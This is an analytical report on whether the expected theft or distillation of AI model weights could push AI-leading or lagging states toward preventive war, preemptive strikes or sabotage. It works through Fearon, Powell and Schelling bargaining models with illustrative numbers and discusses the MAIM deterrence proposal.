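# Preventive motives, first-strike pressure and exploitation windows when an AI lead may be stolen

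## AI leads, weight theft and three kinds of pressure

AI companies compete to build the most capable models, and governments increasingly treat the result as a matter of military power. American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are ahead, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are some months behind. In this report, the leader is the side with the more capable AI and the laggard is the other side. Either can be a company or a state, and the difference matters because a company cannot go to war.

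Much of the leader's advantage is stored in a file of model weights. A rival who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it, so a leader may come to expect that its lead will end in theft. Writers on AI and security often say that such a leader must "use it or lose it". The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where it described missiles that an enemy's first strike would destroy in their silos unless they were launched before it. Applied to AI, it has come to cover three pressures with different causes. A state may want to attack because power is shifting against it, to strike first because it expects an attack at any moment, or to use a tool before it stops working.

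### What a thief takes

During training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the next prediction slightly better. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Once training ends, anyone with the weights, some fairly ordinary software and enough chips can run the model.

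Unlike a stolen tank, stolen weights remain with their owner, because the thief takes only a copy. Security engineers distinguish the confidentiality of data (who can see it) from its integrity (whether anyone has altered it) and its availability (whether the owner can still use it), and weight theft damages only confidentiality. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, makes the same distinction for stolen research. Sabotage, by contrast, corrupts the model or wrecks the data centre that runs it. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) names theft and sabotage together as dangers to American AI companies. Grouping them makes sense for security planning, which has to stop both, but the difference matters for questions of war, because a leader whose weights are stolen loses only its monopoly and can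 still do everything it could do before.

A thief may prefer an unreleased model, since leading companies keep stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, from the American think tank IAPS, argues that the real risk is the theft of these unreleased models.

A rival can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. This is called distillation, which technology companies defined in a 2026 open letter as "the practice of using one model's outputs to help train or improve ..." (quoted in CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute*). The imitator sends the leader's model many questions, stores the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026)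 accuses six Chinese companies of drawing billions of tokens (fragments of text) out of American models since at least late 2024, often through proxy services that hid who was asking. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to the scale, the evasion of access rules and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. The signatories of the open letter rejected the charge that Moonshot's Kimi model is based on stolen material.

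A firm that uses distillation learns from another company's model but must still train its own, which takes chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from one of the companies that complain about distillation, concedes that Chinese firms need a minimum of compute (the chips and data centres for training and running AI) before distillation works well.

Research secrets include training recipes, model designs and tricks for preparing data. They are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and one can leak in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen insight gives "a generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's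 judgements of its answers. A rival that learned the method before its publication would have gained no model, but with enough compute, data and engineers it could have improved every model it went on to build. The two categories overlap a little, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

The speed of the loss may affect a leader's state of mind as much as its size. Weight theft can end a model's exclusivity in a day, whereas distillation and careless talk erode a lead over many months, slowly enough that the leader can watch it happen and plan for it.

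### How long a lead is, and how large

People measure leads in two ways. A lead in time is the number of months the laggard needs to reach the leader's present level. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at at least several months and argued that tighter policy could extend it to between 12 and 24 months. A lead in capability is the gap between the two sides on the same day. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article against sacrificing AI regulation for speed, measures the lead this way, using figures from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. War on the Rocks reports that the index's 2026 edition puts the lead at 2.7%.

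Either kind of number can mislead. Tests have ceilings, and two models that both score near the top may differ a good deal on harder work. The size of a lead also depends on the skill in question, so a country can be well behind in one skill and close in another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

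A lead of a given number of months is a larger gap in effective compute when progress is faster. Researchers often track progress by effective compute, which is the computation that goes into a model, adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. If effective compute multiplies by g every year, a lead of m months is a factor of g^(m/12). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms contribute roughly a threefold gain each year and larger training runs roughly a fivefold one, so g is about 15. At that rate, a six-month lead is a factor of nearly 4, and a year's lead is a factor of 15. If g were 2, a six-month lead would be a factor of only 1.4. If AI systems took over most AI research and pushed g to 100, it would be a factor of 10.

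Effective compute measures inputs, so ten times as much does not make a model ten times as clever. How much a given multiple improves a model in practice is uncertain, but it is clear enough that more compute helps, and the advantage carries over to other technologies that AI might speed up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. On that forecast, six months would bring about five years of progress at the old pace. Rendall and colleagues also give the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before an army can use them. A laggard six months behind in the laboratory might therefore be much less than five years behind in the field.

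A lead is perishable if its holder expects to lose it within a foreseeable time, and one reason to expect this is theft. The leader or the laggard may expect theft before any has happened, and this belief can drive decisions even when it is wrong. A government that is sure a rival will have the weights by spring will plan accordingly, whatever the rival's spies can actually do.

### Three pressures with different causes

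A state has a preventive motive when it expects its relative power to decline. It may then prefer to fight now rather than be weaker later, even if nobody is planning to attack it. For example, a state might bomb a neighbour's unfinished reactor years before the reactor could yield a bomb. Both states would be better off making a bargain and avoiding the damage of fighting, but the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its strength once it has it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

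Preemptive pressure arises in a crisis, when one side thinks the other is about to strike and that going second would be worse than going first. For example, an air force acts under preemptive pressure when it learns that enemy bombers are fuelling for a raid and hits them on the runway that morning. First-strike instability occurs when both sides' forces are open to attack, so each has this reason to move first and knows that the other has it too. AI can add to this instability if states fear that it could find their missile submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence for their enemy. Rendall and colleagues point out that such fears need not be justified to make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

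An exploitation window is the period in which a capability still works. A navy that has captured an enemy codebook can read the enemy's signals until the codes change, so each day of waiting loses some of the book's value. Using the codebook can also shorten the window, because an enemy that meets the navy at every rendezvous will soon guess why and change the codes. Similarly, an attacker can use a software flaw only until it is fixed. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025, and each fix closed the window for anyone who already knew of the flaw.

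| | Preventive motive | Preemptive pressure | Exploitation window |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the actor expects to change | Relative power: the rival will be stronger later | Peace itself: the rival is about to strike | The capability: a rival will copy, counter or patch it |
| Who feels the pressure | The side that expects to decline, whether leader or laggard | Any side whose forces are open to attack, often both at once | Only the holder of the capability |
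| Over what time | Usually years; months if AI progress is fast | Hours or days | The life of the capability |
| Does it need a fear of attack? | No; fear of later weakness is enough | Yes | No |
| What would remove it | An end to the power shift, or a promise that the rising side cannot break | Forces that survive a first blow, or good evidence that no attack is coming | A capability that lasts, or defenders who close the gap before anyone uses it |

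The preventive motive and the exploitation window are easy to confuse because both involve a deadline, but they have different aims. A state with a preventive motive wants to stop its rival from growing stronger, so its action has to hurt the rival. A state holding a capability that will soon expire wants to use it, and the target could be a third country, a terrorist group, or nobody if the use is peaceful. "Window of opportunity" is a looser phrase that covers both.

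### How the words get mixed up

The "digital first-strike" incentive that Abiri describes is much closer to a preventive motive than to first-strike instability. Abiri argues that the incentive arises because AI development inside commercial data centres is hard to monitor and because of the "irreversible advantage of deploying one's own AGI weapons first". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) In the passage, nobody is about to attack, and there are no forces that a first strike would destroy. Each side is racing to deploy first because it fears a lasting shift of power, since the first side's advantage may become permanent. The distinction matters for policy because putting missiles in better silos would ease a first-strike problem but would not help here.

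A few paragraphs earlier, Abiri imagines an AGI in charge of cyber defence "launching preemptive attacks on any system it deems potentially hostile". Attacking a system that is only potentially hostile would be preventive rather than preemptive, because no attack from it is imminent. The same mistake is common outside AI. The American government described its 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemption, although no Iraqi attack was imminent. The word "preemptive" may appeal partly because it sounds like self-defence. Abiri's main argument concerns regulation and does not depend on the strategic vocabulary.

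Anthropic's paper is a milder case. Anthropic warns that "the window of opportunity to lock in that lead" may soon close. This window is the chance to keep Chinese companies short of chips and to block distillation, not a chance to use some AI capability before it expires. The reasoning is preventive in form (act now, before the balance becomes less favourable). But a preventive motive need not end in war, and the remedies Anthropic proposes are export controls and law enforcement. It also hopes for peaceful relations with China.

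Rendall and colleagues distinguish preventive war, which states have resorted to when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, from the first-strike fears that shorten tempers in a crisis. In the same discussion, they mention analysts who think espionage would make any AI advantage short-lived, and present this view as a reason to worry less.

A leading state that expects its rival to steal its weights and draw level might feel a preventive motive, or might want to use a cyber capability while no one else has it. Theft seems less likely to create preemptive pressure, because copying a file destroys nothing; something else would have to endanger the leader's forces or data centres. A leading company can't attack or deter anyone, but it can rush a model out, and Anthropic expects companies in a close race to feel pressure to skip safety measures. Expected theft may have the opposite effect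 on the laggard. If it is confident of getting the weights in a few months, it has less reason to fear that the leader will pull away for good, and so less reason to attack before that happens.

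## The case that a fading lead creates a motive for preventive attack

Theft leaves the leader's own capabilities intact, but a laggard that can run the leader's best model may be harder to defeat and may drive harder bargains in the years afterwards. A leader that sees this coming may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Political scientists developed this reasoning to explain older wars between rising and declining states. Their theory is precise enough that one can add a probability of theft and work out when the leader would do better to fight.

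### Why a foreseeable decline can lead to war

Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, traced the motive to a government's belief that its military power is falling relative to a rival's, and to its fear of the consequences. Levy expected the motive to grow with the speed of the decline, the size of the eventual gap, the likelihood of a later war, and the chance of winning now with acceptable losses. It also depends on the government's willingness to take risks and its domestic problems. Because the decline is relative, a state that is growing stronger can still have a preventive motive if its rival is growing faster. The theory can therefore apply when a rival steals AI technology, even though the leader loses none of its own capability.

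Theft could make the leader's decline very fast, but a copied model only brings the thief level with that model. The leader would end up behind only if the laggard had some other advantage that the AI lead had been offsetting, such as a larger navy or more factories. Levy (2011) argues in *Preventive War* that a limited shift can still provoke an attack if it carries the rival across an important military threshold, and gives nuclear weapons as the clearest example. Stealing a model that could design new weapons might carry a laggard across such a threshold, but stealing a slightly better coding assistant probably wouldn't.

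War destroys things that both sides value, so two sensible governments should prefer a peaceful deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that they can fail to reach one when power is shifting because of a commitment problem. No court or police force can hold the rising state to a promise of restraint, so the declining state cannot rely on that promise.

The motive can arise even if neither government is unusually aggressive, both agree on who is stronger, and each fully understands the other's aims. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" later.

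Fearon also suggests that a rising state could avert a preventive attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes did this by letting their rivals make compensating gains. A laggard with stolen weights would find this difficult, because returning the file would not show that it had kept no other copies. It could promise beforehand not to steal the weights, but spying is secret, so the leader could not easily check whether it was keeping its promise.

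### Fearon's condition, step by step

In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize every year, forever. The prize stands for whatever they dispute, such as territory, trade terms or influence over other countries, and is worth 1 a year in total. Each year the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts what is left or goes to war. The winner of the war keeps the whole prize from then on.

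The condition depends on four quantities. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p1 this year and p2 in every later year. The harm that war does to the declining state is c, measured in years of the whole prize, so c = 2 is as bad as losing the whole prize for two years. The discount factor, d, is the value of a benefit next year as a fraction of its value this year. At d = 0.9, next year's prize is worth nine tenths of this year's, and holding the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1−d), or 10, times this year's prize.

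If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability 1−p1 and pays the cost of war, so fighting is worth:

(1−p1)/(1−d) − c

If it waits, it faces a stronger rival next year. That rival will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves the declining state with exactly what war would be worth at the new odds:

(1−p2)/(1−d) − c

To get this result, the rising state takes a share of p2 + c(1−d) each year. In the meantime, it might make concessions to avoid an attack, but the most it can concede this year is the whole prize, worth 1. The best the declining state can hope for from waiting is therefore:

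1 + d × [(1−p2)/(1−d) − c]

The declining state fights if war now is worth more than this. Multiplying both sides by (1−d) and cancelling terms gives Fearon's condition:

d·p2 − p1 > c(1−d)²

The left side is roughly the size of the power shift. The right side is the cost of war times a very small number, 0.01 at d = 0.9. The cost of war does so little to restrain the declining state because waiting doesn't really save it that cost. The stronger rival will know how much the declining state wants to avoid war and will raise its demands by that amount, so waiting only delays that cost by a year.

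### Putting theft into the condition

Suppose the leader would have a 70% chance of winning a war against the laggard today, and stolen weights would make the odds even. In Fearon's terms, the laggard's chance of winning today, p1, is 0.3, and its chance a year from now, p2, is 0.5 if the theft happens by then and 0.3 if it doesn't. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how far a stolen model would change the outcome of a war.

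If theft is certain, the leader should fight unless the war would cost it more than 6 years of the whole prize. Dividing the left side of the condition, 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.15, by 0.01 gives a limit of 15 years, but the condition holds only while the laggard's later demand is no more than the whole prize. At a cost of 15, that demand would be 0.5 + 15 × 0.1, or twice the whole prize. The demand reaches the whole prize at a cost of 5. With any higher cost, peace after the theft is worth nothing to the leader, so it chooses between fighting, worth 7 − c, and one year of full concessions, worth 1. Fighting is worth more only when c is below 6.

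Now suppose theft has only some probability, q. For war costs of up to 5, the leader's choice comes down to three amounts:

- Waiting costs the leader 1.8q on average, because a theft would take away 0.2 of the prize every year from next year on.
- Waiting gains it 0.3, because the laggard gives up the whole prize for a year, and the leader's odds in a war would be worth only 0.7 a year.
- Waiting also puts off the cost of war by a year, which is worth 0.1c.

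The leader fights only if 1.8q is greater than 0.3 + 0.1c. When q is one sixth, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3. Below that probability, the leader has no reason to fight even a war that would cost it nothing, because a year of full concessions is worth more to it than the expected loss from waiting.

| Probability of theft within the year | Highest cost of war the leader would accept, in years of the whole prize (Fearon's model) | Largest share of the whole prize that war could destroy (Powell's model) |
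|---|---|---|
| Certain | 6 | about 13% |
| One half | about 5.2 | about 6% |
| One third | 3 | about 3% |
| One quarter | 1.5 | about 1.5% |
| One sixth or less | none | none |

The last column applies the same odds to Powell's (2006) version of the model, from *War as a Commitment Problem*, in which the declining state makes the offers and the cost of war is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. After the theft, the leader concedes only what the laggard could win by fighting and keeps whatever peace has saved. Even if theft is certain, the leader fights only if war would destroy less than about 13% of the prize, which is equivalent to 1.3 years, compared with 6 in Fearon's version. The two costs aren't quite the same, because Powell's counts damage to the whole prize and Fearon's counts only the leader's own losses. But most of the difference comes from who has more bargaining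 power after the theft. A leader that has lost its monopoly still has its own model, chips and army, so Powell's figures may be the better guide.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, in a single period, than the two sides together save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. If the same shift happened in small steps over many years, the rising state could make enough concessions to its rival at each step to avoid war.

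The cut-off is one sixth in both versions, but this depends on the laggard having a full year to make concessions. If the leader expected the theft within a month, the laggard could offer only a month's worth of concessions, and the cut-off would fall to about one in 75. It also seems unlikely that a government planning to steal a model would hand over everything in dispute to be left alone until the theft. It would more probably deny the plan. If it conceded no more than the leader's present odds already justified, any chance of theft would give the leader some motive to attack, provided the losses from war were small enough.

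### What the model leaves out

In the model, the winner of a war keeps the prize for ever, but a laggard could rebuild after an air raid on its data centres. In the example, preventing the theft for good is worth 1.8 years of the prize to the leader, while a strike that delayed the theft's effects by two years would be worth about 0.34 years. As Levy points out in the 2011 article, a strike may not be worth the risk if the rival can recover within a few years.

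The example also assumes that without theft the laggard would stay behind forever. That is generous, because leads in AI have recently lasted months. If the laggard would catch up on its own a year after the theft, the leader would lose only that year's advantage, or about 0.18 instead of 1.8. The leader might still fear the laggard's progress, but theft would no longer be much of a reason to fight. Expected theft gives the leader a strong motive to attack only if it believes that its lead would otherwise last, or that it could use a short lead to gain a permanent advantage.

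The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either country would surely lose far more in a nuclear exchange than six years of whatever they dispute, so no row of the table would justify a war that led to one. Nuclear weapons may also make the power shift smaller. If the laggard could retaliate after any attack, the leader's 70% chance of victory means little, and a stolen model might not change much. The exception, and the most dangerous version of the power shift, would be a model that could help its owner destroy or block the other side's missiles. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, whose model gives the clearest case for a preventive motive, doubts this would succeed, because even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. Fearon set out this view in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International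 Security* (2025), a collection of papers.

The two states in the model also calculate more coolly than real governments do. Levy's 2011 article cites evidence that people take bigger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, so a declining state might gamble on a war it shouldn't fight. But elected politicians face the political consequences of a war they start, whereas they can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. Levy cannot think of any war that a preventive motive was enough to cause by itself, which is a good reason to treat that motive as adding to other quarrels.

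Powell shows that even without a power shift, a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival year after year costs more than trying to remove the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". An AI leader might similarly tire of guarding its weights and racing to stay ahead. But guarding weights is presumably much cheaper than maintaining a nuclear arsenal, so this seems a weak reason for anyone to attack over theft.

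### How likely an attack is in a race for advanced AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They asked whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They analysed three scenarios for preventive military action and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

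The revised version identifies four variables, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. These are the nature of the expected power shift, the effectiveness of the various ways of stopping it, the costs of those ways, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes excessive demands by a stronger rival as well as armed attack, which is very close to Fearon's idea of a peace that the declining state would hate to accept. A leader would have little to fear from such conflict if it expected a laggard with its weights to sell cheaper software, but much more if it expected an ultimatum over disputed territory.

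Burdette and Demelash judge an attack most likely if officials believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting benefits from being first. A leading state that expects theft expects rapid change, but it can hardly believe that being first brings lasting benefits if a spy can copy the model. To expect both, it would have to believe that its advantage would last if nobody stole the model and that force could prevent the theft. Some officials might hold both beliefs, but doing so requires more than expecting to lose the lead.

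Levy's work suggests why an attack to preserve a monopoly would be the likelier kind. A state that is already weaker rarely starts a preventive war, because it would probably lose, and a state that alone had AGI would probably be the stronger side. The laggard may also have less reason to attack if it expects to get the weights anyway. Some evidence points the other way. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligence, cites a war game of an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a war game risk nothing by attacking, so the result is better evidence of which temptations people notice than of what a government would do. Burdette and Demelash's ranking is a judgement based on theory, since no state has ever had a monopoly on AGI, and they consider both kinds of attack unlikely.

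Beliefs about AI seem to change what people are willing to do. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported on a series of RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would require the government to cut short its usual procedures. An aggressive response need not mean an attack, but cutting procedures short would leave fewer chances for anyone to object.

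Clark sees a dilemma in telling governments how powerful AI may become, since this helps them prepare but may also make them readier to use force. Clark also points out that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a state that is behind then has time to catch up. Slow adoption also gives time to a leader whose weights have been stolen. If the laggard's army would need five years to use the stolen model, the leader has that long to find a response short of war.

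### What the leader could attack

A state with a preventive motive has reason to attack only if force would stop the power shift. Bombing a rival's unfinished reactor destroys it, but a thief can keep copies of stolen weights on ordinary disks in any number of places, and an attacker could not be sure of finding them all. An attack after the theft therefore cannot undo it, and the leader would have to target something other than the weights.

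The most obvious target is the laggard's compute, together with the power plants that supply it. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a few surviving data centres might be enough to run the stolen model for the most important military work. An attack on compute would do more to reduce the laggard's ability to train the next model or to run the stolen one on a very large scale. Burdette and Demelash recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" as protection against preventive attack, and a laggard that expected an attack could follow the same advice.

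If the leader struck before the theft, it could hope to make the weights useless to the laggard once stolen. But it would be starting a war over a theft that hadn't happened, and asking its allies to support it on the basis of secret intelligence. It would also need a quick success. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* examined twelve power shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945 and found that in most of them the declining state's military strategy predicted the outcome. War was likely if that state planned a war of manoeuvre, which promises a fast victory, and power shifted peacefully if it planned a war of attrition. A leader might expect an attack on data centres to be fast and clean, which could make it more tempting than the likely results would justify.

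Sabotage is a smaller step than open war. The leader might damage a data centre's cooling system or corrupt the laggard's training runs by a cyberattack. The best-known proposal of this kind is mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as an analogue of nuclear deterrence, in which rivals answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. MAIM is mainly a threat against a state that is pulling ahead, but a leader could use the same methods against a laggard that was about to catch up. Sabotage costs less than bombing and is easier to deny, but its effects are likely to be more temporary, because the laggard can replace the equipment and reload the model from a copy. In Levy's terms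 it is an alternative to preventive war, though in practice the difference depends on whether the victim responds with force.

The leader could instead make a demand backed by a threat, for example that the laggard must close a certain data centre or have it attacked. If the laggard complies, the leader gets what it wants without fighting. But the leader has to be able to check that the laggard has obeyed, and although satellites can show that a large data centre has gone dark, they can't show that somebody has deleted a file. The laggard also has to believe that the leader will leave it alone afterwards. This is Fearon's commitment problem again with the roles reversed, since a laggard that gives up its compute becomes weaker and has no guarantee against further demands. If the laggard refuses, the leader must either carry out the threat or show that it was bluffing. *Promoting Stability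 on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to the MAIM proposal, rejects having great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other, and relies instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

Leaders have much cheaper alternatives to all these uses of force. Fearon's model takes the power shift as given, but a leader can do a good deal to prevent the theft of its own weights. Suppose better security reduced the probability of theft in the example above to one sixth. For wars costing up to five years of the prize, the leader would then do better to pay for the security than to fight, as long as the security cost less than a tenth as much as the war. Any war between nuclear powers could be enormously expensive, so a tenth of its cost could pay for a very large security budget.

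A leader can also prepare for the laggard having the model. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead. In the example, this would lower p2. If stolen weights raised the laggard's chance of winning from 0.3 to only 0.33, instead of 0.5, the leader would have no motive to fight, no matter what fighting would cost, even if it was certain that the theft would happen.

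This comparison holds only if the leader's government can get the security it needs. Companies own the weights and may not want to pay for protection against a foreign state. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that very tight security would probably require a state to centralise its development of superintelligence to an extreme degree, which would make the whole project easier for an adversary to destroy in a single attack.

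## The case that vulnerable AI projects create pressure to strike first

If two rivals each had a single, centralised AI project, and each knew that the other could wreck its project within hours, a government might decide in a crisis that waiting was too dangerous. This would be preemptive pressure rather than a preventive motive. In the late 1950s, American strategists studying bombers and missiles worked out how such pressure arises, and the recent argument about sabotaging AI projects draws a good deal on their work.

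### Why it matters who can hit back

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) asks whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The analysis became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, where Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

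Two armed men facing each other would gain nothing by shooting first if each could count on living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear weapons. Many people at the time compared the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle, each unable to kill the other without dying itself. Wohlstetter objected that owning nuclear weapons did not guarantee the ability to retaliate, because an enemy might destroy bombers on the ground. Deterrence therefore depends on the force that would survive an attack. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving one.

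Schelling argued that the nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. Stability therefore depends more on protecting weapons than on protecting people. Missiles accurate enough to destroy other missiles give their owner a reason to fire first, but missiles that can hit only cities do not.

### When waiting becomes the worse bet

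A government in a crisis can strike or wait, and so can its rival. That makes four possible outcomes, and the government puts a value on each:

- P is the value of peace, when neither side strikes.
- F is the value of striking alone.
- D is the value of a war in which both sides strike.
- S is the value of being struck alone.

Let q be the probability that the rival will strike. Waiting is then worth (1−q)P + qS, and striking is worth (1−q)F + qD. Striking is the better choice when q is above a threshold:

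q* = (P−F) / ((P−F) + (D−S))

P−F is how much you lose by attacking a rival that was going to leave you alone, and D−S is how much you lose by holding back when the rival was about to attack. Schelling gives the same threshold as odds in a footnote. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calls the threshold the "critical risk" and uses a simpler version in which striking first has the same result whatever the rival does.

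Suppose, for illustration, that undisturbed peace is worth 0, striking alone −10, both sides striking −40 and being struck alone −60. The government would then strike if it thought the chance of being attacked was above a threshold of 10/(10+20), or one third. At 40%, for example, it would attack even though every war on this scale is worse than peace.

| Situation | P | F | D | S | Strike if the chance of being attacked is above |
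|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed forces, secure peace | 0 | −10 | −40 | −60 | 1/3 |
| Hardened forces, secure peace | 0 | −10 | −40 | −45 | 2/3 |
| Exposed forces, theft expected | −5 | −10 | −40 | −60 | 1/5 |
| Hardened forces, theft expected | −5 | −10 | −40 | −45 | 1/2 |
| Exposed forces, peace as bad as striking alone | −10 | −10 | −40 | −60 | 0 |

Hardening reduces the damage from being struck. If it raises S from −60 to −45, the threshold doubles to two thirds, so it would take much more alarming news to make the government strike first. The rival's threshold rises too, because a surprise attack on hardened forces brings a heavier reply. If the rival's value for striking alone fell from −10 to −25, its threshold would rise from one third to about 0.56.

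Weapons that are powerful but exposed have the opposite effect. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put fixed, unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would have made an American first strike more damaging, but a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed most of them. Each side would have preferred to strike first even when less certain that the other would attack, although the missiles added to American strength.

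### What expected theft does to the threshold

A leader that expects a rival to steal its model weights expects less from peace. If that lowers the value of peace, P, from 0 to −5, the threshold for striking first falls from one third to one fifth, even though neither side's forces have changed. Ellsberg similarly argued that lost prestige, lost allies and trouble at home could make peace look worse to the Soviet Union and so weaken deterrence.

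The preventive motive and preemptive pressure combine here but remain distinct, because the preventive motive lowers P while preemptive pressure comes from the gap between D and S. If P fell to −10, the leader would lose nothing by attacking even if it was sure that no attack was coming, and the war would be purely preventive. If instead the leader's forces were so safe that being struck alone was no worse than a war in which both sides struck, the threshold would be 1 whether peace was worth 0 or −5. Fear of attack would then give the leader no extra reason to strike first, however much it worried about theft.

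The calculation also assumes that a strike would prevent the theft or make it useless. If the laggard would get the weights despite a strike, the leader should subtract 5 from all four values, and the threshold returns to one third. Copies are easy to hide, so expected theft probably lowers the threshold by less than the full drop from one third to one fifth. A leader in a crisis might overlook this, or might hope that destroying the laggard's chips would make the stolen weights useless.

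A small change in one side's threshold can lead both sides to attack. Suppose each government knows there is a 25% chance that the other will attack for bad reasons, such as a false alarm or a reckless general. If each would strike first only when the chance of being attacked exceeded one third, both wait. If expected theft lowers the leader's threshold to one fifth, the leader attacks. The laggard can work this out, so it now expects an attack with certainty and has reason to strike first, even though it values peace as much as before. Schelling likewise found that when calculating players know these basic risks, the risk of war either stays where it started or becomes a certainty, rather than growing gradually.

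Schelling did find that imperfect warning can make sober governments gradually frighten each other. A radar operator can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and with any given equipment, guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival usually responds by lowering its own standard of evidence. The process may settle down or keep escalating. Both sides would be better off if they agreed to wait for better evidence, but neither can easily check what orders the other has given its officers.

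### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI projects are already open to attack and that states should keep them that way. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang now runs AI at Meta. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it alone might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear forces, and if the state lost control of it, the rivals would be in danger too. Either way, the rivals would have good reason to stop the project before it was finished.

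Rivals would also have the means to wreck an AI project. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and which no one can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. A state that tries to dominate through AI must therefore expect its rivals to wreck the attempt, which should deter it from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already describes the situation between the major AI powers.

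"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) ranks the ways a state could attack a rival's AI project from least to most escalatory. The first is spying on developers' messages and devices, followed by covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then missile strikes, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper describes missile strikes as probably unnecessary. It also proposes that states agree not to build heavily fortified data centres, following the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would remain open to retaliation.

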